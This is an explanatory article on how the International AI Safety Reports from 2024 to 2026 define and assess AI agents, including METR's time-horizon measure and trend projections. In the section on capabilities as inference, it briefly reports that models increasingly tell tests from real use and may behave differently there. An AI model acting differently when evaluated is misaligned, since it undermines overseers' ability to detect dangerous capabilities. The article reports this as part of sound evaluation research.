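# AI agents and autonomous task completion in the International AI Safety Reports, 2024 to 2026

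## The report series and how it judges what AI can do

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks or be adapted by developers to do so. Governments called for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Its five publications between May 2024 and February 2026 cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known methods of reducing those risks work. AI agents, which plan, take many steps and act on their environment with little or no human oversight, became one of the series' main subjects over that period. How reliable its findings on agents are depends on who writes the reports and how they judge what AI systems can do.

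### Mandate and authorship

According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries present on the second day of the summit agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, the most capable AI of the day, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. Procedural rules followed in February 2024, when the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) committed the series to "up-to-date syntheses of scientific literature" and to an open, publicly known process. The UK government based its guiding principles partly on the practice of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

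Governments have a formal role in the series because they nominate members of its Expert Advisory Panel. The first publication, the Interim Report of May 2024 (*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio, 2024), listed nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, had joined by the first full edition, the 2025 Report. The second full edition, the 2026 Report (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), listed nominees from 29 countries and the same three organisations. The United States had a nominee in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 list.

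Panel members advise the writers, who decide the content under Bengio's lead. The panel commented on the scope and the full draft of the Interim Report, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe its part in the 2026 Report as technical feedback only. Every full edition states that the writers had full discretion. The headline counts of contributors (75 experts for the Interim Report, 96 for the 2025 Report and over 100 for the 2026 Report) include panel members and senior advisers, but the 2026 Report's writing team had just over 30 members.

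Drafts of the 2026 Report went first to outside specialists. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies could comment on an assessment of their own products. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither industry nor government influenced the content of the 2025 Report, but that assurance comes from the government that commissioned the work and supplies its secretariat. The review procedure is probably a better safeguard than the assurance, because the writers choose which of the reviewers' comments to accept.

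The reports recommend no policies. In the Interim Report, Bengio and the other writers left policymakers to weigh the opportunities of advanced AI against its risks and to decide how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. The contributors acknowledged that they still disagreed about both capabilities and risks, and the report includes a section on differing views.

### The five publications

| Publication | Month | Purpose | Length |
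|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | First summary of the evidence, for the AI summit in Seoul | 90 pages before the references |
| 2025 Report | January 2025 | First full assessment, for the AI summit in Paris | 229 pages before the references |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New evidence on capabilities and what it implies for risks | Short report |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | New evidence on technical safeguards and risk management | Short report |
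| 2026 Report | February 2026 | Second full assessment, for the AI summit in India | 156 pages before the references |

The 2026 Report has a shorter main text and a narrower scope than the 2025 Report. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 Report covered. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel.

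The writers had not originally planned the Key Updates, but added them because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *First Key Update* that significant changes were happening within months, sometimes weeks. The chair and the two lead writers repeated the argument for a wider audience in an opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). The first update came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The first covers what AI systems can do and is much more useful for studying agents. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers what researchers, companies and governments were doing about the risks.

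No sixth publication seems to have followed between the release of the 2026 Report on 3 February and early December 2026. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), revised on 1 June 2026, still counts two Key Updates since January 2025. A reader could mistake the preliminary report that the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released on 1 July 2026 for a new edition. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as one of the panel's co-chairs. The panel is a separate body with a wider brief that includes human rights, culture and child safety.

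### How the writers arrive at a finding

The International AI Safety Reports summarise work published by others and contain no original tests of AI systems. The closest they come to new research is in the 2026 Report, which includes forecasts and scenarios of future AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD respectively.

Much AI research appears without peer review, and the reports use some of it. For the Interim Report, Bengio set out criteria for a high-quality source: it should make an original contribution, engage with the existing literature, discuss objections in good faith, and describe its methods and their limits. Influence in the scientific community also counted. These criteria leave room for judgement and allow a company's report on its own model to count as evidence.

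The findings are mainly statements of expert agreement and scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In the Interim Report, for instance, most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could hold a fluent conversation over several turns and help programmers, but could not reliably avoid false statements or do useful household chores as a robot. One benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, has over 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote in more than 100 subjects. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models answered about 26% of them correctly as of August 2025, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024.

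Scores like this go out of date quickly. The 26% was a sound summary of the evidence in October 2025, but newer models score well above that on the same exam, so it is badly misleading as a description of AI in late 2026.

The cut-off date for evidence therefore matters as much as the publication date. Writing of the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024, and the UK government published it on 29 January 2025. In those eight weeks, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note about these results at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*. He admitted that he was among the experts who had until recently thought one of the results out of reach, and he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk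 assessments were written. He also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI had information on how o3 performed in real use. The chapters themselves still describe the evidence before o3.

Shorter reports have the same problem on a smaller scale. The First Key Update gives the best score on one set of programming problems as "over 60%", but by the day of its release the best score was over 70%, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The 2026 Report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months later. Even a study published just before a report's cut-off must have tested models that were available some time earlier. Most of the series' statements about agents are therefore better read as a record of what researchers had shown by a certain month than as an estimate of what the newest system could do.

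### One model, two systems

A benchmark score also depends on whether a model or a system was tested. In the Interim Report, Bengio distinguished an AI model, the "raw, mathematical essence" of an application, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components to make something useful. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app was, at the time of that report, a system that ran on GPT-4. The other components can be as simple as a text box and a filter for harmful content, but they can also change what the model can accomplish.

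Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. A user pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a fix. The model returns a corrected version as text, which nobody has run yet. If the correction breaks another part of the program, the user finds out only after copying it into the file and running the program's tests, which are small checks that compare the program's output with the right answer.

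The same model can also run in a loop. Ordinary software, called a scaffold, sends it the bug report and a list of commands it may use, called tools, for opening files, changing files and running the tests. The model replies with a command to open the file, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the contents. The model then replies with an edit, and the scaffold applies it, runs the tests and returns the results as text. If two tests fail, the model can use the error messages in its next reply. The loop ends when all the tests pass or when it reaches a limit, such as twenty rounds.

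The same model can have very different success rates in the two cases. Suppose, as a made-up example, that it writes a correct fix on 40% of its attempts. A user who accepts the chatbot's first answer then gets a working program 40% of the time. If the loop allows three independent attempts and the tests catch every wrong fix, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the system succeeds about 78% of the time. Real gains may be smaller, since a model that misreads a bug once is likely to misread it again, and incomplete tests will pass some wrong fixes. They may also be larger, because error messages give the model information it lacked on the first attempt.

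If someone then put a few hundred such bugs into a benchmark, the same model could score 40% or 78%, and both figures would be correct. This matters when scores rise over time. The 2025 Report charts leading models' results from June 2023 to December 2024, and Bengio noted beneath the chart that some of the more recent models, including o3, benefited from improved scaffolding and more computing power during the test. Part of the rise therefore came from the scaffolding and the added computation, but the chart doesn't show how much.

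### Why a capability is an inference

The Interim Report explains why there is no settled answer to which of the two figures is the model's true ability at fixing bugs. AI research has no widely accepted definition of "capability", Bengio wrote, partly because nobody observes a capability directly. Researchers observe behaviour, which means the outputs or actions a system produces in a given context, including the prompt. They summarise that behaviour over many contexts to form an impression of what the system can do.

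The passage names two complications. First, users and researchers keep finding new ways to get better results from a model after its release. Telling a model to "think step-by-step", for example, improved its answers without retraining. Second, what a system can do depends partly on its affordances, the Interim Report's term for the tools and resources available to it. A system connected to the internet through a web browser can look things up and act on the world in ways it could not before.

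One well-documented success establishes that a system can do a task under some conditions. A failure establishes less, since a better prompt or scaffold might have turned it into a success. Early assessments can therefore underestimate what a system can do. They can also overestimate it, because performance under one set of conditions may not carry over to others. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues collected evidence of this for benchmarks. Test questions sometimes appear in the training data, so a model may be recalling an answer it appears to work out. In one study, the scores of models built for step-by-step reasoning fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. Most evaluations are also in English only, which leaves performance in other languages uncertain.

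In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, and often seem to overstate its usefulness. The 2025 Report similarly acknowledged that capabilities remain hard to estimate and describe reliably. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to that edition from the field of system safety, highlights this admission and stresses that the difficulty concerns technical means of assessment. The 2026 Report adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves differently in the two settings, an evaluator who sees only the test may miss a dangerous capability.

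## What the reports mean by an AI agent, and how its place in them changed

The bug-fixing loop described in the previous section, in which a model runs commands and reads the results, is a simple AI agent. The Interim Report, the 2025 Report and the 2026 Report all use the term, but their definitions differ enough to change which systems count as agents. In 2024, the Interim Report treated agents mainly as something developers were trying to build, but by 2026 the report treated them as a familiar kind of AI and discussed them in many parts of the text.

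### Three definitions

In the glossary of the Interim Report, Bengio defined AI agents as systems that can work through several steps towards a "high-level goal" while people supervise them little or not at all. With a high-level goal, such as "find three suppliers and ask each for a price", the person states the result and leaves the steps to the system. The glossary's examples are browsing the internet, sending emails and sending instructions to physical equipment.

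The 2025 Report has a longer definition, which appears word for word in two sections of its capabilities chapter. It defines an agent as a general-purpose AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adaptively perform tasks with several steps and "uncertain outcomes along the way", and interact with its environment, again with little to no human oversight. Interaction includes creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents.

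The planning requirement means that the system works out the steps itself, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that a developer wrote in advance. The phrase about uncertain outcomes means that the system has to cope when a step goes wrong. For example, an agent that tries to book a train and finds it full must look for another train or another day without asking the user for new instructions. Delegation lets an agent hand part of a job to another agent and use the result.

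The Interim Report had already covered planning and delegation in its glossary entry for "scaffold", the software around a model. The entry describes AutoGPT, an agent built on GPT-4, whose scaffold prompts the model to break a task into sub-tasks, assign them to copies of itself, save important information and browse the internet. The 2025 Report made these features part of its definition of an agent and added a requirement to adapt to uncertain outcomes.

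In the introduction to the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues describe agents as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". According to the first chapter, developers design agents to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, and give them tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. With these tools and the code that connects them to the model, an agent can make plans, remember important details and act with much less help from people. A diagram shows the model in the centre, planning, reasoning and using tools in repeated rounds.

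This account mostly describes how developers build an agent, whereas the 2025 definition describes what an agent must be able to do. Neither 2026 description mentions uncertain outcomes or delegation. The 2025 wording is the most useful of the three for deciding whether a particular system is an agent, because only it requires the system to adapt.

### Which systems count

A code-completion tool is the easiest case to classify. It suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. It meets none of the three definitions of an agent, because it takes no action of its own and does nothing without a person. The 2025 Report discusses GitHub Copilot, an early product of this kind, as a coding aid, separately from agents.

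A fixed workflow is harder to classify. Suppose a company runs a program every night that collects the day's invoices, uses an AI model to extract the supplier and amount from each, enters them in a spreadsheet and emails the accountant. The program takes many steps towards a goal, and nobody watches it. It arguably meets the Interim Report's definition, and it fits the short phrase from the 2026 introduction. It fails the 2025 definition because a developer wrote the plan and the program cannot adapt when an invoice arrives in an unfamiliar format. Without the requirements to plan and adapt, much ordinary office automation would count as an AI agent if it included an AI model.

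Whether a chatbot with web search counts as an agent under the 2025 definition depends on how it searches. If it runs one search and summarises the results, it hardly plans, and nothing it finds changes what it does next. If it finds that two pages disagree, then rewrites its query and opens more pages until it resolves the disagreement, it is planning and adapting, so it is an agent for that task. The 2025 Report lists answering questions by browsing the web as an example of a task for agents.

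In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues use ChatGPT, including its web access, to illustrate an ordinary AI system, and they list a separate product, ChatGPT Agent, among the agents. Web access alone therefore does not make a system an agent. But the same list includes OpenScholar, which searches scientific papers and writes an answer with citations, and so is close to a chatbot with a search function. The report seems to apply the term "agent" more loosely in the list than in its own description.

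A coding agent that spends an hour building a feature a user asked for meets every definition. It reads and edits the files, runs the tests and changes its approach when they fail. The definitions are about what a system can do, so a system that can work alone is still an agent when the user has to approve every command, though a strict reader might disagree. The broader reading is probably the intended one, since the 2026 list includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, without any condition on how people supervise it. A count of agents in use would therefore not show how much work they do unsupervised.

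The reports' definition of an agent leaves it unclear how to count a team of agents. Suppose one agent divides a software project among three others, which write the code, test it and document it. Each of the four is an agent, but the whole team also fits the definition, since the reports allow an AI system to contain more than one model. Organisations could therefore differ on whether to report the team as one agent or four. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write of "AI agents or multi-agent systems" as if these were two things, but their list of agents includes Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of cooperating agents, as a single entry.

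The list's categories also overlap. Agents appear as one type of general-purpose AI, alongside language systems, image generators, video generators, robotics systems and predictors of biological molecules, but most of the agents listed run on language models. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears under language systems, while Claude Code, which runs on models of that family, appears under agents. In the 2025 Report, Bengio described the scaffold that turns a language model into an agent as a "thin layer of additional software". A developer with access to a capable model can therefore build an agent without training a new model.

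### Autonomy as a matter of degree

The Interim Report's glossary treats autonomy as all-or-nothing. It defines an autonomous system as one that can operate, take actions or make decisions "without the express intent or oversight of a human". An agent asked to fix a bug fits this definition if it also deletes an old file that the user never mentioned.

Everywhere else the reports treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In the Interim Report, Bengio wrote of systems acting with "increasing autonomy", and in the 2025 Report he named improving the autonomy of general-purpose AI as a direction of research. The 2026 Report refers to "more autonomous" agents. The definitions also allow for degrees, since they refer to "little" or "limited" oversight. The 2026 wording most easily covers products whose users occasionally check the work.

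The four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed for the 2026 Report describe these degrees in the most detail. If progress stalls, Bengio and colleagues write, AI systems will still typically need substantial human support, including detailed prompts, background information and review. If progress slows, they will be comparable to useful assistants, able to use a computer and to deal with people or services in a limited way on the user's behalf. If progress continues at its recent pace, people will typically give only high-level directions, and systems will complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month. If it accelerates, systems will work towards broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change.

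Across these scenarios, people direct the AI system less and less. They stop explaining each step and checking each result, and in the last scenario the system also adjusts the goals. The systems also differ in memory, learning and physical skill, and a system could be strong in one and weak in another, so the scenarios are not a scale of autonomy.

None of the definitions sets a threshold at which a system becomes autonomous enough to be an agent. The closest thing to a unit of autonomy in the 2026 Report is the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own. This measures what an agent can do without help in a test, not how much freedom people give agents at work, since a company may check every action of a very capable agent or let a weak one run unattended.

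### The agent's place in each edition

The two Key Updates of late 2025 were short reports on selected developments, so the fairest comparison is between the three long ones.

| Edition | How it describes an agent | Where agents appear | Main message about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Does multi-step tasks towards a high-level goal, with little or no oversight | Last of seven technical risk factors; executive summary; glossary | Developers are working to create them |
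| 2025 Report, January 2025 | Plans, adapts to uncertain outcomes, acts and delegates, with little to no oversight | Second of nine key findings; defined term in the capabilities chapter; a listed type of general-purpose AI | Companies are investing in them, but most are too unreliable for widespread use |
| 2026 Report, February 2026 | Acts in the world with limited oversight, using tools and memory | Part of the first of seven key developments; an update and a diagram in the first chapter; summaries of risks | They do some useful work, but basic errors limit them |

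The Interim Report of May 2024 barely mentions agents in its account of what AI could do. It names five types of general-purpose AI model, from chatbots to predictors of molecular structure, and agents are not among them. Its lists of what most experts thought AI could and could not do contain no agent tasks. One passage in the capabilities chapter describes "virtual agents", but these are 25 characters controlled by ChatGPT in a virtual town. The chapter refers readers to the part of the report on risks for progress on agents that do work for people.

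Bengio's reason for this in the Interim Report was that, at the time, people mostly used general-purpose AI directly, as a tool. Someone might ask a chatbot for code and then decide what to do with it. Developers were starting to build systems that could control a web browser or run code as well as write it. They aimed to make AI faster and cheaper to use by reducing the need for human involvement. Existing examples included agents that browsed the web, assisted with research, or wrote, ran and fixed code.

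Agents come last among the report's seven risk factors, but the order means little because the report does not rank them. They are the only factor with a separate heading in the text, and the executive summary also names their development as a technical risk factor. It matters more that the report discusses agents among the risks, where it presents their development as something that could make several other dangers worse.

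By January 2025, agents appeared near the front of the report. Bengio mentioned them in his foreword, and the second of the nine key findings is about them. That finding is cautious about what agents could do at the time. It opens by noting that many companies were investing in agents, and it states only that sophisticated agents "would be able to" use computers to complete longer projects than existing systems could.

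The list of things that AI could not do also changed. In 2024 it included developing entirely new complex ideas. In 2025 that item was replaced by carrying out long projects independently, such as multi-day programming or research projects. The new item is a limit on agents, and its appearance is a sign of progress, because there is little reason to single out multi-day projects until systems can handle shorter ones. The executive summary described most agents as "not yet reliable enough for widespread use".

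The 2026 Report gives agents more space in the body but less prominence in the key developments and executive summary. None of the seven key developments is about agents alone. The first lists "autonomous operation" with mathematics and coding as an area of improvement, and it mentions agents only to illustrate the progress in coding. The part of the executive summary on capabilities does not use the word "agents". They come up later, under cyberattacks and reliability.

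The first chapter of the 2026 Report, by contrast, has a separate update on agents, and one of its main points on current capabilities is that they are "increasingly able to do useful work". The foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, names "agentic models" alongside language and vision models as a focus of the edition. By 2026, agents were familiar enough that the Report could discuss them wherever they were relevant, without presenting their existence as news.

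The clearest difference between the two full editions is that the 2025 key finding says companies "are now investing" in agents, while the corresponding 2026 statement says agents "can now reliably complete" some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. The limit on multi-day projects did not change. The 2026 statement covers evidence published before December 2025 and is now out of date. By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

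### Evidence on investment and deployment

All three reports state that companies were putting money and effort into agents. The Interim Report refers to "growing investment" in more autonomous systems. The 2025 Report uses the strongest language, describing "heavy investment" since May 2024, and explains that companies expected agents to be economically valuable. The 2026 Report states that AI companies had focused more on agents over the previous year, especially for software engineering and operating computers.

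None of these passages gives a figure for spending on agents. The large sums in the 2026 Report are for computing infrastructure, such as Meta's plan to spend $65 billion and OpenAI's to spend $500 billion. That infrastructure will serve chatbots, image generators and the training of new models as well as agents, and the report does not break the sums down by use. The claim of heavy investment in agents is plausible, but it does not show how much of the industry's effort went into them or how fast that share grew.

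Within about a year, the reports' typical example of an agent changed from an experiment to a product that customers could buy. The 2025 Report gives three examples: AutoGPT, which is an open-source project, and two research systems called Sibyl and The AI Scientist. The 2026 Report's examples include ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, both sold by leading AI companies. It also describes Manus AI as a popular agent that can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

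There is little evidence on how widely people use agents. The 2026 Report states that agents are "increasingly common across industries" and that the digital infrastructure for them is expanding. It mentions research, software engineering, robotic control and customer service as uses. The passage gives no figures for how many agents are in operation, how many organisations use them or what share of work they do.

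The report cites three sources for the claim that agents are increasingly common. Two are marked with the asterisk that the series uses for work published by AI companies or written largely by their staff. Such companies may know more than anyone about how customers use their products, but they also have an interest in reporting rapid growth. The report later cites one of these two sources for the less flattering point that many businesses are struggling to adopt AI successfully. It also cites the third source, which has no asterisk and is therefore the most independent, for the point that information about AI agents is limited and inconsistent.

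The precise adoption figures in these reports cover AI tools in general, so they don't measure how widely people use agents. The 2025 Report cites a 2024 survey of over 65,000 software developers by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, in which 63% of professional developers used AI tools in their work, up from 44% the year before. Those tools include code completion and chatbots. The 2026 Report's figure of at least 700 million weekly users covers leading AI systems of every kind, and most of those people may never have used an agent.

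Agents may also spread faster in some fields than in others. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of their release. In healthcare, AI systems that match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 60% of workers worldwide, often lack the necessary expertise and computing infrastructure. These observations are about AI in general, but the obstacles are probably greater for agents, since an organisation has to give an agent access to its files and accounts before the agent can do much. According to the 2026 Report, experts disagree about whether such gaps will close quickly or last for years.

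### Why the agent's place changed

At different times, the reports give some support to three explanations for why agents became more prominent: agents got better, companies invested more in them and built more products around them, and researchers found better ways to measure them.

Investment best explains why agents became more prominent between the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. The 2025 Report's key finding on agents is about investment, and the same edition describes most agents as too unreliable for widespread use. On performance alone, agents would hardly have come second among nine findings. The 2025 Report was drawing attention to where companies were heading and what might follow if they succeeded.

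Agents were also improving during those months. The Interim Report had already noted that accuracy on two difficult tests of agents had risen by factors of 2.2 and 7.1 within a few months, compared with strong GPT-4 baselines. Those gains are less impressive than they sound because the starting scores in 2023 were low. The 2025 Report added that agents were "rapidly becoming more reliable" on tests of their potential to automate work. Better performance therefore contributed to the change in 2025, but it does not explain why the headline was about companies.

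The texts attribute the change in wording between 2025 and 2026 mainly to improvement in the agents themselves, but they explain that improvement differently in each edition. In 2024, Bengio stressed the underlying models, since each new generation tended to make agents more capable. In 2025, he described the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model as an advance that people considered important for building agents. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues credited better ways of combining models with tools. These accounts are compatible, because an agent depends on both its model and its scaffold, but none of the editions estimates how much each contributed.

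Better measurement also played a smaller role. The 2026 Report's statement that agents can do half-hour coding tasks, "up from under 10 minutes a year ago", depends on a method of expressing performance as task length. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report had no comparable headline figure. The method made progress easier to describe to policymakers. Researchers also applied it to older models and found that task lengths had been rising since 2019, so the progress was not an artifact of the new method, and some of the improvement reported in 2026 was under way before the series began.

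Editorial choices also affect comparisons between the reports. The UK government commissioned the Interim Report six months before its publication, and Bengio wrote in it that the short time had limited its scope. The 2026 Report has a narrower scope than the 2025 Report, so agents would take up a larger share of it even if the writers had added nothing about them. The place a report gives agents is therefore a poor measure of how much they had improved, though it is a fair guide to what the writers wanted policymakers to notice.

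## Measuring agents by the length of the tasks they complete

The length of the tasks that agents can complete is a more direct measure of their progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed this measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and estimated how long a task could be before an agent's chance of success fell to 50%. They call this length the agent's 50% time horizon. The paper first came out in March 2025 under a slightly shorter title, and the team later added newer models.

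### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sets. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems that each take about eight hours. The other 66 tasks are single steps of programming work that take a person between one and 30 seconds. The team wrote them because the earliest models in the study could complete almost none of the tasks in the other two sets.

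In one of the shortest tasks, the agent has to say which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster.

The team then found out how long each task takes a person. Most of the people they timed were contractors working professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, they used the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total.

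A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 70. One very slow attempt affects the geometric mean less than it affects the ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, because people had eight hours to get the best score they could.

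Each agent attempted each task about eight times, using a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python code. A program scored each result. If a task's score could fall between success and failure, the team set a pass mark based on human performance, so that every run counted as one or the other. The calculation does not include the time the agent took.

Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes, and the agents' success rates fell as task length rose. The last step was to fit a curve to this decline for each agent:

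p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers that the team estimates for each agent. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the difference in the brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, the difference in the brackets drops by one each time the task length doubles.

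The team chooses the h and β that make the agent's successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a dozen crossword puzzles, for example, do not dominate the result.

### The 50% and 80% horizons

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success rate |
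|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, e^(−x) must equal 0.25, so x is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386. Then 0.6 × (log₂ 60 − log₂ t) = 1.386, and log₂(60/t) is 2.31. Since 2 to the power of 2.31 is about 5, the task must be about five times shorter than 60 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, so the same curve has a β of 0.87 there.)

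The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. With a β of 1, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of 23 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.54 to 0.69. The "length of task an agent can do" can therefore differ by a factor of five for the same agent, depending on the success rate used.

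Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Growth was roughly exponential, with the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

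*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a commentary on these results, credits the measure with putting very different tasks into "a common currency". The commentary also takes the clear trend line as a sign that the measure captures something real. This inference is reasonable, but a clear trend on one set of tasks does not show how far it extends to other tasks.

### Common misreadings

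METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and frequently asked questions, explains that a two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent far less time. An agent could also run all night on tasks and still have a short time horizon.

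An agent may consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task of that length after a failure may therefore help little, since the agent may be unable to do it.

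Many short jobs also do not count as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### Task length in the successive reports

METR published its method after the 2025 Report came out. The Report cites only a precursor, a study of 77 tasks in which agents solved nearly 40%, about as many as people solved when limited to 30 minutes.

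The half hour in that study is a limit on people's working time, not the length of the tasks that agents could do. A person with 30 minutes will finish the short tasks in a mixed set and run out of time on the long ones, and the agents may have solved a different 40%. The "half an hour" in the 2025 Report therefore measures something different from the "half an hour" in the 2026 Report, and the matching figures do not show that agents made no progress in between.

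The First Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, was the first in the series to use the time horizon. The update reported that the leading 50% horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours over the previous year. That is about 2.7 doublings, or one every four and a half months, which is much faster than the long-run rate of one every seven months.

In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues switched to the 80% horizon for their headline claim that agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour coding tasks. The list of key developments includes this claim but not the success rate, which appears later, in the section on capabilities by 2030. An agent that fails one time in five is reliable only in a loose sense, and they acknowledge that 80% is probably too low for autonomous use in many professional settings.

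The edition's other figures fit together reasonably well. According to its section on limitations, the best systems succeed 50% of the time on tasks of just over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes. The first length is about five times the second, as the example above would suggest. The growth from under 10 minutes a year earlier also fits the edition's seven-month doubling time, which would take an agent from 9 minutes to 30 in twelve months.

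The faster growth in the First Key Update is consistent with this, because the two publications use different success rates and probably different starting dates. Comparing the best models at two moments also depends heavily on the individual models. The 80% figure was the better choice for a headline because it is closer to what a non-specialist would mean by "can do", but the success rate should have appeared beside it.

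### Projecting the trend

Bengio and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. In the same section, they also give 2027–2028 for the hours-long tasks. These projections assume an 80% success rate and a task length that doubles every seven months.

Task length must double four times to go from half an hour to eight hours, a full working day. If each doubling takes seven months, agents would reach eight-hour tasks 28 months after the end of 2025, in the spring of 2028. If each takes four months, they would reach them after 16 months, in the spring of 2027.

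The gap widens with time. By the start of 2030, the 80% horizon would grow from half an hour to about 58 hours (seven working days) if it doubled every seven months, and to about 2,000 hours (a year of full-time work) if it doubled every four. An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon at the end of 2025 was 15 minutes instead of 30, every date would be one doubling time later, or seven months at the slower rate.

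Kwa and colleagues stressed this difference in their extrapolation. Their central estimate was that the 50% horizon would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. Starting from an earlier model, they calculated that halving its horizon would delay the date by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

Some evidence for a faster rate already existed when the 2026 Report was written. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have sped up since 2024, though they had only seven leading models from that period. The seven-month figure was cautious and defensible, since it covers six years of models. A range of four to seven months would have informed policymakers better, because the choice between those two figures affects the 2030 estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

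The trend may not stay steady. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat, but they also expected AI to speed up AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would make later doublings faster. Bengio and colleagues add that reaching success rates high enough for production use may require innovations.

### METR's revisions and measurements in 2026

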